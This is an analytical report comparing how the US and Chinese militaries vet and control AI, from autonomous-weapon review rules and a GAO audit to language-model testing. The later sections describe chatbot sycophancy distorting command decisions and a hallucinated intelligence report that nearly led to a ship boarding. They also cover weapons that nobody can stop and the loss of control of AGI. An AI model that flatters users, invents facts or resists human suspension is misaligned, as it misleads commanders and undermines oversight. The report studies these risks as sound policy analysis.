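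More weapons may soon need the senior review. The department plans to start operating an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, whose mission includes building uncrewed systems rapidly (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### What did auditors find in ten projects?

The GAO audit is rare evidence of whether project teams follow the tenets. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance and help with tactical decisions.

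| Subject | Answers about the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in operations | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Requirements aligned with the tenets | Four said theirs were not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |

These figures come from NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which differ slightly on the second row. NPR reports that four officials said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, while EconoTimes reports that none of the requirements in those four projects matched them.

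Finding risks is part of a tester's job, so the four teams that had found none may be more worrying than the six that had, unless their projects were too new to have been examined. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were in early stages. A project could also meet the aims of the tenets without citing them. For example, a contract requiring the drone to mark fewer than 1% of lorries would do more for civilians than a sentence about ethics.

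The three officials who did not know about monitoring are harder to excuse, even for early projects, because detecting drift in a recogniser takes advance planning. The team has to arrange for the drone to record its pictures and for someone to check them. Otherwise, a fault could easily last a year instead of a month.

Czyz also said that the tenets are in a memorandum, which is weaker than a department instruction. That is true for most AI projects, but Directive 3000.09 makes compliance with the principles and the pathway mandatory for weapons. If any of the four projects with unaligned requirements was a weapon, its team may have been breaking a binding rule, but the published accounts do not identify them.

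Ten projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had chosen its ten at random, a result of four in ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74% for the true share. GAO cautions against generalising from the ten. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, months before the new AI strategy, so it could not measure the strategy's effects.

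The findings about the central organisation do not depend on this sample. In February 2026, the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts, leaving about one person for every 126 known projects. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the AI office was restructuring. The council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, so most of the survey took place while it was inactive. By April 2026, nearly four years after the department published the pathway, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

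Some obstacles were practical. According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the audit by the news site Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps reported that it could not use the responsible-AI tools on classified systems. The Air Force had trouble seeing inside suppliers' proprietary models, which makes the "traceable" principle hard to apply.

GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. The department agreed and had made neither change by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the audit appeared.

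### Have these rules ever held back a weapon?

In 2019, about seven years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official said he could not comment on individual weapons, Human Rights Watch (2023) reported. In 2026, DefenseScoop still described the department as largely unforthcoming about the reviews. The 2019 statement concerned the original directive, but it is still relevant because Lawfare judged the 2023 version to be similar in substance.

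Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations for the lack of reviews: either no proposed weapon met the conditions for one, or the department had granted waivers. Developers may also have kept an operator's decision in their designs to avoid two rounds of approval by senior officials, a process that CSIS called "incredibly rigorous". In that case, the lack of reviews would be a sign that the directive had succeeded in restraining autonomous weapons. The public record does not show which explanation is right. The number of reviews, refusals and waivers would do much to settle this, and the department could probably publish it without describing any weapon.

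The process also relies on each armed service to decide whether to submit its own weapons for review. A working group advises on borderline cases when asked. The directive calls for a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, which discourages careless classification, but nobody outside the department can see those records.

Supporters of the directive point to what could happen without it. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former marine, warned Hegseth in a letter that weakening the safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel American forces. Gallego asked about protection for civilians in those countries, but much of the letter is about American troops, bases and influence. Military self-interest alone can therefore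 support much of the case for safety, but that case would be weaker for civilians in an enemy country, where the United States has no bases to lose.

The department has also promoted responsible AI as a way to adopt AI faster. According to GAO, the 2022 pathway presented it as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption, and officials said the Responsible AI Division's task was to do so by building trust, and also to streamline regulatory barriers. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the 2023 directive, said it would help the country remain a global leader in safety and in developing and deploying new systems, according to the Department of Defense.

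None of this makes the rules insincere. A crew that understands its drone's weaknesses will use it better and hit fewer lorries by mistake. But when ethical aims conflict with the mission, both the directive and the 2026 strategy give priority to the mission. There is no public example of the department rejecting or delaying an effective weapon because it failed an ethical principle, though such a decision would probably be secret.

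## What does the PLA mean by controllable AI?

The American principles call an AI system governable if, among other things, people can switch it off. Chinese writers use a broader word, controllable (可控). It can mean that someone has the technical means to stop or correct a system, that a commander makes the decisions, or that the Communist Party commands the armed forces. Each meaning calls for different tests of the small armed drone:

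| Meaning | Question about the drone | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Technical control | Can anyone stop or correct it? | How many stop commands arrive in time, with and without jamming |
| Command authority | Does an officer decide what it attacks? | Whether officers notice and reject bad recommendations in the time they have |
| Party command | Does it obey only the chain of command that leads to the Party leadership? | Whether it rejects unauthorised orders, and whether headquarters can override a unit |

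The tests in the last row are inferred from how the PLA is organised, because no publicly known Chinese document lists them.

These meanings of "controllable" can conflict. Suppose the drone's crew halts an attack because the marked targets look like lorries, and a distant headquarters overrides them. The drone has obeyed authorised people throughout and the Party's command is intact, but the officer nearest to the mistake no longer decides whether to attack.

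### How do military writers connect the three?

Technical control and command authority usually appear together in PLA writing about AI. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) examines how *PLA Daily* has written about AI since 2018. The newspaper's writers describe weapons with a person "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", in order of increasing autonomy. Commanders delegate some autonomy but keep the authority to intervene, though that authority has little effect if the stop command does not reach the weapon.

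A system can be controllable in this sense without a human constantly steering it. A contributor to PLA Daily (2023) wanted uncrewed vehicles to hold formation, avoid threats and carry out a crewed vehicle's orders with relative autonomy. The contributor thought existing vehicles were not autonomous enough for a fast, confusing battle.

*PLA Daily*'s position on command authority has changed little. An article on 31 December 2024 said AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). On 3 December 2026, a contributor argued that algorithms are good at fast calculation and recognising patterns, while people understand complex situations, make value judgements and bear final responsibility. The newspaper remains enthusiastic about the technology, and in July 2026 it carried a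 call for a leap in intelligentized command and control.

Testers cannot measure final responsibility, but they can measure some of what an officer needs to exercise it. In November 2026, another *PLA Daily* contributor warned that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it. The drone could hide uncertainty by drawing the same box around an object whose score barely passes the threshold and one whose score passes it easily. Testers could find out whether crews make better decisions when they see the scores.

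The link to the Party is harder to show from the newspaper. Lim found that, in its defence of human command, the language of commanders and battlefields appears well over 20 times as often as the language of Party control. One of the more explicit political statements is in the navy's newspaper, where Zhang (2024), in *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, tells sailors that however AI develops, they must hold to the principle that "war serves politics". Zhang also expects new weapon systems to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model", so political direction of a war does not seem to require a person at every step.

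Party command is connected to commanders' control of AI mostly through the PLA's command structure. The Party commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission, where Xi Jinping, as chairman, has the final say. A commander's right to decide is therefore delegated by the Party, even when an article never mentions the Party. Party command is probably an assumption behind the writing on commanders rather than a separate requirement for AI.

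Discipline rules that the commission issued at the end of 2025 come closer to making it a condition of assurance. According to Lim, they warn against "false war-preparedness", "fabricated training results" and incomplete implementation of the system that gives the chairman final authority. The rules are not specifically about AI, but they treat honest reporting, which every test depends on, as a matter of obedience.

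### What has China told other states?

China set out its position at a UN conference on conventional weapons in December 2021. The *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) says that weapon systems "must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time".

"At any time" would be demanding if a tester took it literally. Suppose the crew realises that the target is a lorry ten seconds before the drone releases its weapon, and sends a stop command once a second. Jamming lets each command through with probability q. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is:

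1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

That is 97% if q is 0.3, but 65% if q is 0.1. Heavy jamming could block every command. To show that the crew fails to stop the drone less than 1% of the time, testers would again need 299 trials without a failure, this time for each kind of jamming.

Engineers could instead make the drone hold its fire whenever it loses contact with the crew. This would protect the lorry, but the enemy could then use a jammer to stop the drone from attacking its launchers. The paper calls for "efforts", so it does not specify how much combat performance a country should give up.

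Other phrases in the paper also imply work for testers. Treating people as "the final subject of responsibility" would require records of who approved each attack. Avoiding "the premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences" would require someone to define "premature". The ministry sets no acceptable failure rate and names no testing body. It writes about what "countries need to" do and does not describe the PLA's own practice.

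China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is more specific. It proposes a ban on weapons that have all five of these traits:

- They carry enough explosive, or another means, to kill.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point during the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn by themselves, to a degree that exceeds human expectations.

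Acceptable weapons, by contrast, are "always under human control", and people can suspend them at any time. They also comply with the basic principles of the law of war, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

These two categories leave a large gap. A lethal weapon can have or lack each of the other four traits, which makes 16 combinations. The proposal bans one of them. At most two are acceptable, because an acceptable weapon can have none of the four traits except perhaps learning. The remaining 13 belong to neither category. Some of those would make little sense in practice, but a drone that reliably distinguishes launchers from lorries and that nobody can recall is quite plausible. The paper also encourages more specific criteria for autonomy and learning, which testers would need to judge whether a weapon had exceeded human expectations.

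The paper also treats reconnaissance drones as harmless, however autonomous they are, because their autonomy is not part of the "killing chain". Yet it lists observation as a link in that chain. Unarmed drones that find targets for artillery would probably fall outside the rules, as with the American directive.

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Engineers could test part of this by checking that no software can issue a launch order without a person's command. But the statement covers only the decision, so human control would be intact even if a leader ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles. A year later, China and every other nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risk, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain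 Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). They may have objected to something other than human control.

China has also become less willing to sign the declarations of the summits on responsible military AI:

| Summit | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

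Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that about a third of the countries at A Coruña backed the declaration on the day. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later reached 45 names. The declaration is not legally binding, but according to RSIS it reflects the principle that states should test military AI systematically throughout its life. China and the United States therefore both declined to back a document calling for testing close to what the Pentagon's own test manual requires.

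The Chinese delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapons must "always remain under human control" and that China would "maintain policy transparency", according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The same newsletter reports that Jin Liang, a journalist at *Beijing Daily*, wrote that China doubted vague phrases such as "responsible use" and feared that the rules would entrench Western dominance. He added that China is catching up in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it. This is not an official statement, but Jin openly gives strategic advantage as a reason for not signing.

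The wording also varies between languages. The English text of defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin's March 2026 comments on American military AI says that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control". The Chinese text published by Tencent News (腾讯新闻) has no such clause and says only that people should play the leading role (由人主导) in military uses of AI. A tester could reasonably treat the Chinese version as the weaker requirement. The translator may have added a standard phrase, so the difference is probably not an attempt to hide the commitment from Chinese readers.

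### Does China review weapons for autonomy?

China seems to have no public rule corresponding to the senior review in Directive 3000.09. Its regulation on test and appraisal covers equipment in general and is not publicly known to include a separate approval for autonomous weapons.

China is legally required to review new weapons because it is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, says Beijing gives "precious little visibility" into how it does this. The United States has not ratified the protocol but publishes its own review rules, although neither country publishes the results of its reviews.

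An Article 36 review would not necessarily replace the American procedure. Lawyers could find the drone lawful when a trained crew uses it against launchers, yet never ask whether anyone tested it in snow or whether the crew can stop it under jamming. The 2022 working paper leaves such matters to states, which should "decide on their own specific measures" for the weapons the paper permits.

### Could AI make up for officers whom Xi distrusts?

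In January 2026, China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By August, the commission's only remaining members were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline officer who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that both the removals and the push for AI stem from Xi not fully trusting his officers. Even as experienced commanders are being removed, the PLA's newspaper insists that machines cannot replace commanders.

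Three months before those investigations, Nouwens (2025) made a related argument in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*. She wrote that if corruption in the high command continues, leaders could turn to AI-enabled command "as a means to overcome potential disloyalty". But she also describes AI-enabled command as a distant prospect because systems are unreliable, data is poor and talent is lacking.

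Lim's evidence is strongest on what the PLA says in public. He searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles and counted those that explicitly leave the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander:

| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles that affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
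| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

Most of the increase comes from the newspaper publishing more about AI. Articles that link AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, and the share of those affirming the commander's authority barely rose. The count also relies on keywords, so it includes articles that use the phrase "human-in-the-loop", which can describe an engineering arrangement or someone else's policy rather than a commander's rights.

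Lim finds almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders, but an earlier survey suggests that views are more divided. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Some of the writers expect AI first to advise commanders, then to write whole operational plans, and finally to "dominate battlefield decisionmaking". One argument is that AI could become better than most commanders. Other writers insist that people will remain in charge for the foreseeable future.

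The evidence about Xi's motives is weaker. The goal of speeding up intelligentization and the AI purchase requests that outside researchers have studied both predate the removals of January 2026. Xi's distrust may also predate them, but no public document shows him or the commission choosing AI because of it. Many of the requests were also for small, quick prototypes, which would do little to replace a layer of command.

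The purges do not strictly contradict the newspaper's position either, because an inexperienced officer who approves whatever a machine recommends is still a human making the final decision. Testers would detect the loss of experience only if they checked whether officers reject bad advice.

Incompetence and disloyalty also need different remedies. A planning aid can help a weak officer, but a disloyal officer can ignore it. Software that dealt with disloyalty would have to report the officer's choices to headquarters or carry out headquarters' orders directly. That would strengthen Party command but weaken the commander's authority. It would also shift the loyalty problem to the engineers who maintain the software, whom Xi would then have to trust.

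Lim's most useful point for assurance is that officers who have watched their superiors disappear in purges have a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and AI planning aids would learn from their reports. Suppose a brigade reports 45 working rocket launchers when it has 30. An aid could recommend an attack that needs 40, while a commander who knew the brigade might have doubted the figure. Lim found 340 *PLA Daily* articles that connect AI with data quality, but none that connects the purges with bad data for AI. He accepts that the writers may see the connection but be unable to publish it.

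AI would not necessarily make this worse. Software could compare readiness reports with fuel use and spare-parts orders, and might catch exaggerations that a busy officer would miss. Lim also says systems trained mainly on sensor data, such as target recognisers, are much less exposed.

But people still write the test reports on a recogniser. If testers run 299 trials and see three failures, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 2.6%. If they record the three failures as successes, the same trials seem to show a rate below 1%. A purge gives PLA testers more reason to do this, although there is no public evidence that they do.

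### Is the language of control only diplomacy?

*Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, interprets the 2021 paper as an attempt to look like a responsible international player. The Lieber Institute article makes a stronger case by examining what China would have to give up under its own position. The proposed ban is so narrow that it would not cover many of the systems China is developing. China supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe", after states agree on definitions. In November 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution calling for urgent work towards such a treaty. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against it.

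Yet Chinese officers also raise these concerns with each other. Takagi, a Japanese colonel, concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers. Some of the articles he surveyed warn that a system could get out of control and kill innocent people indiscriminately, and call for keeping a person in the loop. In 2026 the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported that a *PLA Daily* article had called sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when the users are plainly wrong, a "severe threat" to command decisions. Such a warning could be quite useful to officers, though it does little for China's image abroad.

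*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) describes a possible military drawback of human control. Rong and Hu work at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu designed the PLA's first large computer wargame. They say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI on a par with humans, "must remain subject to human control". But they also say that if people refuse to let AGI fire weapons, its value as a deterrent will fall sharply, and if they agree, machines will decide who lives. They don't resolve this dilemma. Their translator found no PLA writing that visibly followed up on their discussion of losing control of AGI.

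*PLA Daily* prints nothing without official approval, so these articles show which worries the PLA allows its officers to discuss, but not how widely those officers share them. The worries are probably real, because many are practical and some weaken the case for weapons the PLA wants. The articles are weaker evidence of concern for civilians. Even without that concern, a one-party state has strong reasons to want weapons that stop when ordered, since a drone that fails to follow its commander's orders could also fail to follow the Party's.

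## How do the two militaries vet large language models?

Large language models, which companies use to build chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Both militaries have begun using them for planning and intelligence work, but the Pentagon's test manual excludes them and no publicly known PLA rule covers them specifically.

### Why chatbots need different tests

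Testers can count a target recogniser's mistakes because it either marks a lorry as a launcher or it doesn't. A chatbot's answers are harder to score. If an analyst asks what a ship is carrying, the answer may be a page of 20 claims. If 19 are right and the other describes a shipment of missile parts that doesn't exist, a score of 95% hides how serious the error is. Such inventions, which researchers call hallucinations, are hard to spot because they read as smoothly as the true claims.

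A chatbot's answer can also depend on what the user seems to believe. Suppose testers give a chatbot the cargo lists of 200 ships with harmless cargo and ask what each ship carries. It gets 180 right, or 90%. They then repeat the questions but add that the analyst suspects weapons parts, and it gets only 120 right, or 60%. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this drop because it asks only the first set of questions, so testers need to ask each question in several ways.

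Militaries also need to test the people who use the model. Defense One (2026) described research at Wharton business school that found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. A Princeton study found that a chatbot's agreeable manner gives users false confidence. A model's score alone is therefore a poor guide to how often an analyst using it will be wrong.

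An outside company usually owns the model, which causes two more problems. Testers may not be able to see the training data, so they can't tell whether the model has already learned the answers to the test questions. The company may also replace the model every few weeks, and each new version needs retesting.

### GenAI.mil and the 30-day rule

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial language models. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the department aims to make such models available to all three million of its military and civilian staff.

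The platform's chatbot soon called an order to kill two survivors of a boat strike "unambiguously illegal", Wilkins reported in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel*. The answer was legally sound, since the law of war protects shipwrecked people, and the chatbot had not simply sided with the department that runs it. But this was only one trial, and a tester would want to know whether the chatbot still called the order illegal when the user described the survivors as dangerous or the order as already approved.

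The January strategy also requires the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Suppose testers want to show, with 95% confidence, that a model makes a serious error in fewer than 1% of its answers on each of 20 military tasks. They would need 299 answers without a serious error for each task, or 5,980 in all. If an expert takes 15 minutes to check an answer, ten people could finish the 1,495 hours of work in a month. To show an error rate below 0.1%, they would need 59,900 answers and about 94 people to check them in the same time.

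So 30 days is enough for a useful check, as long as the questions and the experts are ready on the day of release. Testers could save time by giving the old and new versions the same questions and checking only the answers that differ in substance. If 5% of the 5,980 answers differed, they would have 299 to check. But a month is much too short to learn how officers' habits change once they rely on a model, and a red team would have little time to find weaknesses that a patient enemy might find later.

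Frequent updates make this harder. If a company releases a new version every 45 days and testing takes 30, each version is the newest for only 15 days after it passes. During the 30 days of testing, a commander would have to choose between an older, tested model and the newest, untested one, and the strategy favours the newest.

The Pentagon's AI office has published some work on testing generative AI, but no binding procedure is publicly known. In January 2025 it described a trial in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried language models on tasks in military medicine and reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The trial was a good way to find problems because the participants knew the work, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of answers they examined. Participants in hackathons sponsored by the office had also found biases and made-up facts.

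A separate government review of new models exempts open models, which users can customise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The exemption covers many Chinese models. An executive briefed on the policy told the newspaper that the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. The review seems to check for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into classified systems, so a model that passed could still make errors such as misreading a ship's manifest.

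The Pentagon also uses AI to write reports that Congress requires. It is unclear how anyone checks them for accuracy, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Members of Congress use such reports to oversee the department, so an invented fact could mislead them.

### An air force officer compares 13 models

*Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), by a US Air Force officer, is the most detailed public attempt to rank language models for American commanders. Air University published it, but the views are Perry's own. He suggests judging a model as a commander would judge a lieutenant, by character, competence and control, and divides these into 22 measures weighted from 0.8 to 1.5.

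| Group of measures | Number | Total weight | Share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, including hallucination and sycophancy | 5 | 6.9 | 26% |
| Ethics | 5 | 6.0 | 22% |
| Safety, such as refusing harmful requests | 4 | 4.4 | 16% |
| Fairness | 3 | 3.5 | 13% |
| Robustness to messy or unfamiliar input | 2 | 2.7 | 10% |
| Transparency and accountability | 2 | 2.6 | 10% |
| Privacy | 1 | 0.8 | 3% |

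Perry gives the highest weights to a model's internal knowledge and to its ability to stay accurate when a prompt contains false information. He gives privacy the lowest weight because secret networks already protect the data. Sycophancy gets a weight of 1.1, or about 4% of the total, reflecting his reasoning that a model that repeats a user's biases rarely causes a catastrophe by itself.

Perry also makes what he calls "the case against safety". By safety he means the behavior that companies train into their chatbots, like refusing to discuss explosives. A bomb-disposal team needs that information, and Perry notes that Llama 2, a model from Meta, refused many harmless requests. This kind of safety is narrower than avoiding unacceptable harm to civilians, which he covers mostly under ethics. He gives a model's explicit ethical reasoning a weight of 1.4, because he thinks a model that cannot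 reason about proportionality and necessity is an unacceptable risk. He also prefers too much caution to too little, since a person can overrule a cautious model.

OpenAI's and Meta's models did best on the measures that Perry considers most important. GPT-4 was comparatively weak on explicit ethics and external knowledge. A model from the French company Mistral came second on internal knowledge but did badly on almost everything else.

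The ranking is of little use for choosing a model now. Perry took the results from TrustLLM, an academic benchmark published in 2024, and ran no tests himself. All 13 models date from 2023 or earlier, so a department that followed the 30-day rule would have replaced them long before his paper appeared in March 2026. The questions were also civilian. For example, the privacy tests used emails from the energy company Enron.

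Perry never multiplied the scores by his weights, because the benchmark's measures use different scales. If he had, safety, which he wants to play a limited role, would have counted for over 60% more than robustness, which he calls fundamental. His weights are so close together that the number of measures in a group matters more than the weight of each one. He also had no data for transparency or accountability, so he could not score control.

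That gap matters because Perry thinks a chatbot keeps people in control by its nature, since they write the prompts, interpret the answers and decide what to do. Soon after he published this argument, an American analyst did all three and still almost caused a disaster.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military made plans to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated that identified its cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

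An analyst at Special Operations Command had used AI twice to produce the report, according to Schuler's (2026) summary of CNN's findings, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The analyst first asked a chatbot for intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the mistake look like ordinary analysis.

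Armed troops were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials "dug deeper into the report", according to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo, and the military called off the operation.

Officials caught the error with an old kind of check, going back to the underlying intelligence. Neither a test of the model nor the analyst using it caught the mistake. If officials always re-examine the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, the system worked, though dangerously late. But the next false report might get through if they looked only because somebody happened to be suspicious. According to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no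 single standard for verifying what AI produces.

Even a very accurate chatbot would need such a check because ships carrying nuclear components are rare, like launchers in a district full of lorries. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries them, and the chatbot always flags that ship but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag about 11 ships, ten of them wrongly, so only 9% of its flags would be correct. Suppose an independent check then confirms the true case but only 5% of the false ones. On average, one false flag would remain for every two true ones, so about 67% of the remaining flags would be correct. Using AI to write up the chatbot's answer adds no such check, however professional the result looks.

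CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The case shows how quickly a single unchecked answer can lead armed forces to mobilize. But one case can't show that chatbots have made intelligence worse, because human analysts also make grave mistakes, as they did about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

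*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports two lessons that Chinese commentators drew from the case. Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. Shen Yi, of Fudan University, wanted the two countries to set up ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, which they could do without sharing their models. Both suggestions are sensible, but the article is about American failures and doesn't indicate whether PLA analysts check their own chatbots' answers against several sources.

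### What the PLA fears from chatbots

The *PLA Daily* warning of 9 June 2026 treats sycophancy as a far more serious problem than Perry does. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the article blames training methods and human feedback. People tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree with them. In a headquarters, such a model could distort its assessment and ignore alternatives to support the choice a commander has already made.

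The article warns that this could lead to miscalculation, losses and collateral damage. Most of its argument is about the quality of command decisions, but collateral damage usually means harm to civilians or their property, so the concern is not only about winning. Testers could check for the problem by asking a model to assess the same plan twice, presented once as the commander's favourite and once as a rejected draft.

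The PLA may be particularly vulnerable to chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, argues that Chinese subordinates already filter intelligence to match what their leaders expect. Officers who are used to this from their staff may be slow to notice it in a chatbot.

PLA researchers have also written about false information that reaches a model from outside. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, reviews their work on generative AI in intelligence. In 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences warned that rivals could use AI to forge technical documents and mislead Chinese intelligence. They also wrote that generative AI handles uncertain and biased information poorly, and that there was too little suitable text for training intelligence models, partly because so much of it is secret. In 2024,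 researchers at the National University of Defense Technology argued that deepfakes make information from the internet much harder to use.

Even without hallucinating, a chatbot could mislead an analyst by accurately summarising a forged document, such as a fake missile design. To test for this, testers would need to plant forgeries among real documents and count how many the analyst and the model catch together.

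Haver also notes that intelligence may become less objective if analysts use models that developers have made conform to Communist Party ideology. Few PLA authors could easily discuss this risk, and a test written by people under the same constraints would probably miss it.

### Published Chinese tests

Despite these doubts, the PLA has built its own models. In June 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and other institutions wrote that current language models had serious hallucination problems and were unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence. In the same study, they described a specialised model they had built from one of Meta's Llama models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that this model had outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. The researchers did not explain how they defined performance, so readers can infer almost nothing from the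 comparison about how often the model invents facts.

DataExa, a company in Xiamen, launched a commercial military language model called Tianji in 2023 and has many PLA organisations as customers, according to China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. A PLA joint operations command centre reportedly used Tianji to cut the time for threat assessment, target assignment and damage assessment to eight seconds.

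This figure measures speed, and it seems to come from the company that benefits from it. If an officer has to approve the target within those eight seconds, the officer hardly has time to read the model's reasons, let alone check them. Testers could easily grade some of Tianji's other work, such as its answers about which radars an American aircraft carrier has. Its plans for assigning forces to a battle are much harder to grade because there is no single right answer, and a bad plan may look good until forces try it in battle.

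One Chinese test treated less violence as a success in itself, which is rare in either country's published tests. In computer simulations, an AI system for coastguard commanders cut the risk that a Chinese vessel would use lethal weapons from 0.3% to zero, according to Marine Insight's *Chinese AI System Cuts Simulated Coastguard Weapons-Use Risk From 0.3% To Zero*. The system may not use a language model, and the coastguard is not part of the PLA. The researchers would also need 998 simulated encounters without lethal force to be 95% confident that the new risk is below 0.3%.

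### Are a company's limits a safeguard or a supply risk?

The American company Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wanted assurances that the US military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that when Anthropic would not remove its limits, the Pentagon cancelled the company's contract and turned to OpenAI. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

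The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will keep working, and a company that disapproves of the operation might change or withdraw the model. It is also reasonable to ask why an unelected private company should decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

The argument for the contractual limits is that they keep a model out of uses for which nobody has shown it to be reliable enough. Officials have no time to examine a chatbot's answer further when it is part of an autonomous weapon. The company that built the model may know its weaknesses better than a buyer who has had it for 30 days, and the Pentagon's manual contains no procedure for finding them. In such cases, a contract that forbids the use may be the only safeguard.

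Events in the Iran war support both arguments. US forces used Anthropic's tools in a major air attack within hours of President Trump's announcement that the government would stop using them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). The military evidently depended on a supplier it could not quickly replace, which is a supply risk. But it also trusted the tools enough to use them in combat after the president had ordered the government to stop using them.

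The courts have reached different conclusions about two parallel designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. These rulings concern the government's powers and Anthropic's rights, so they don't settle whether Claude was reliable enough for any military task.

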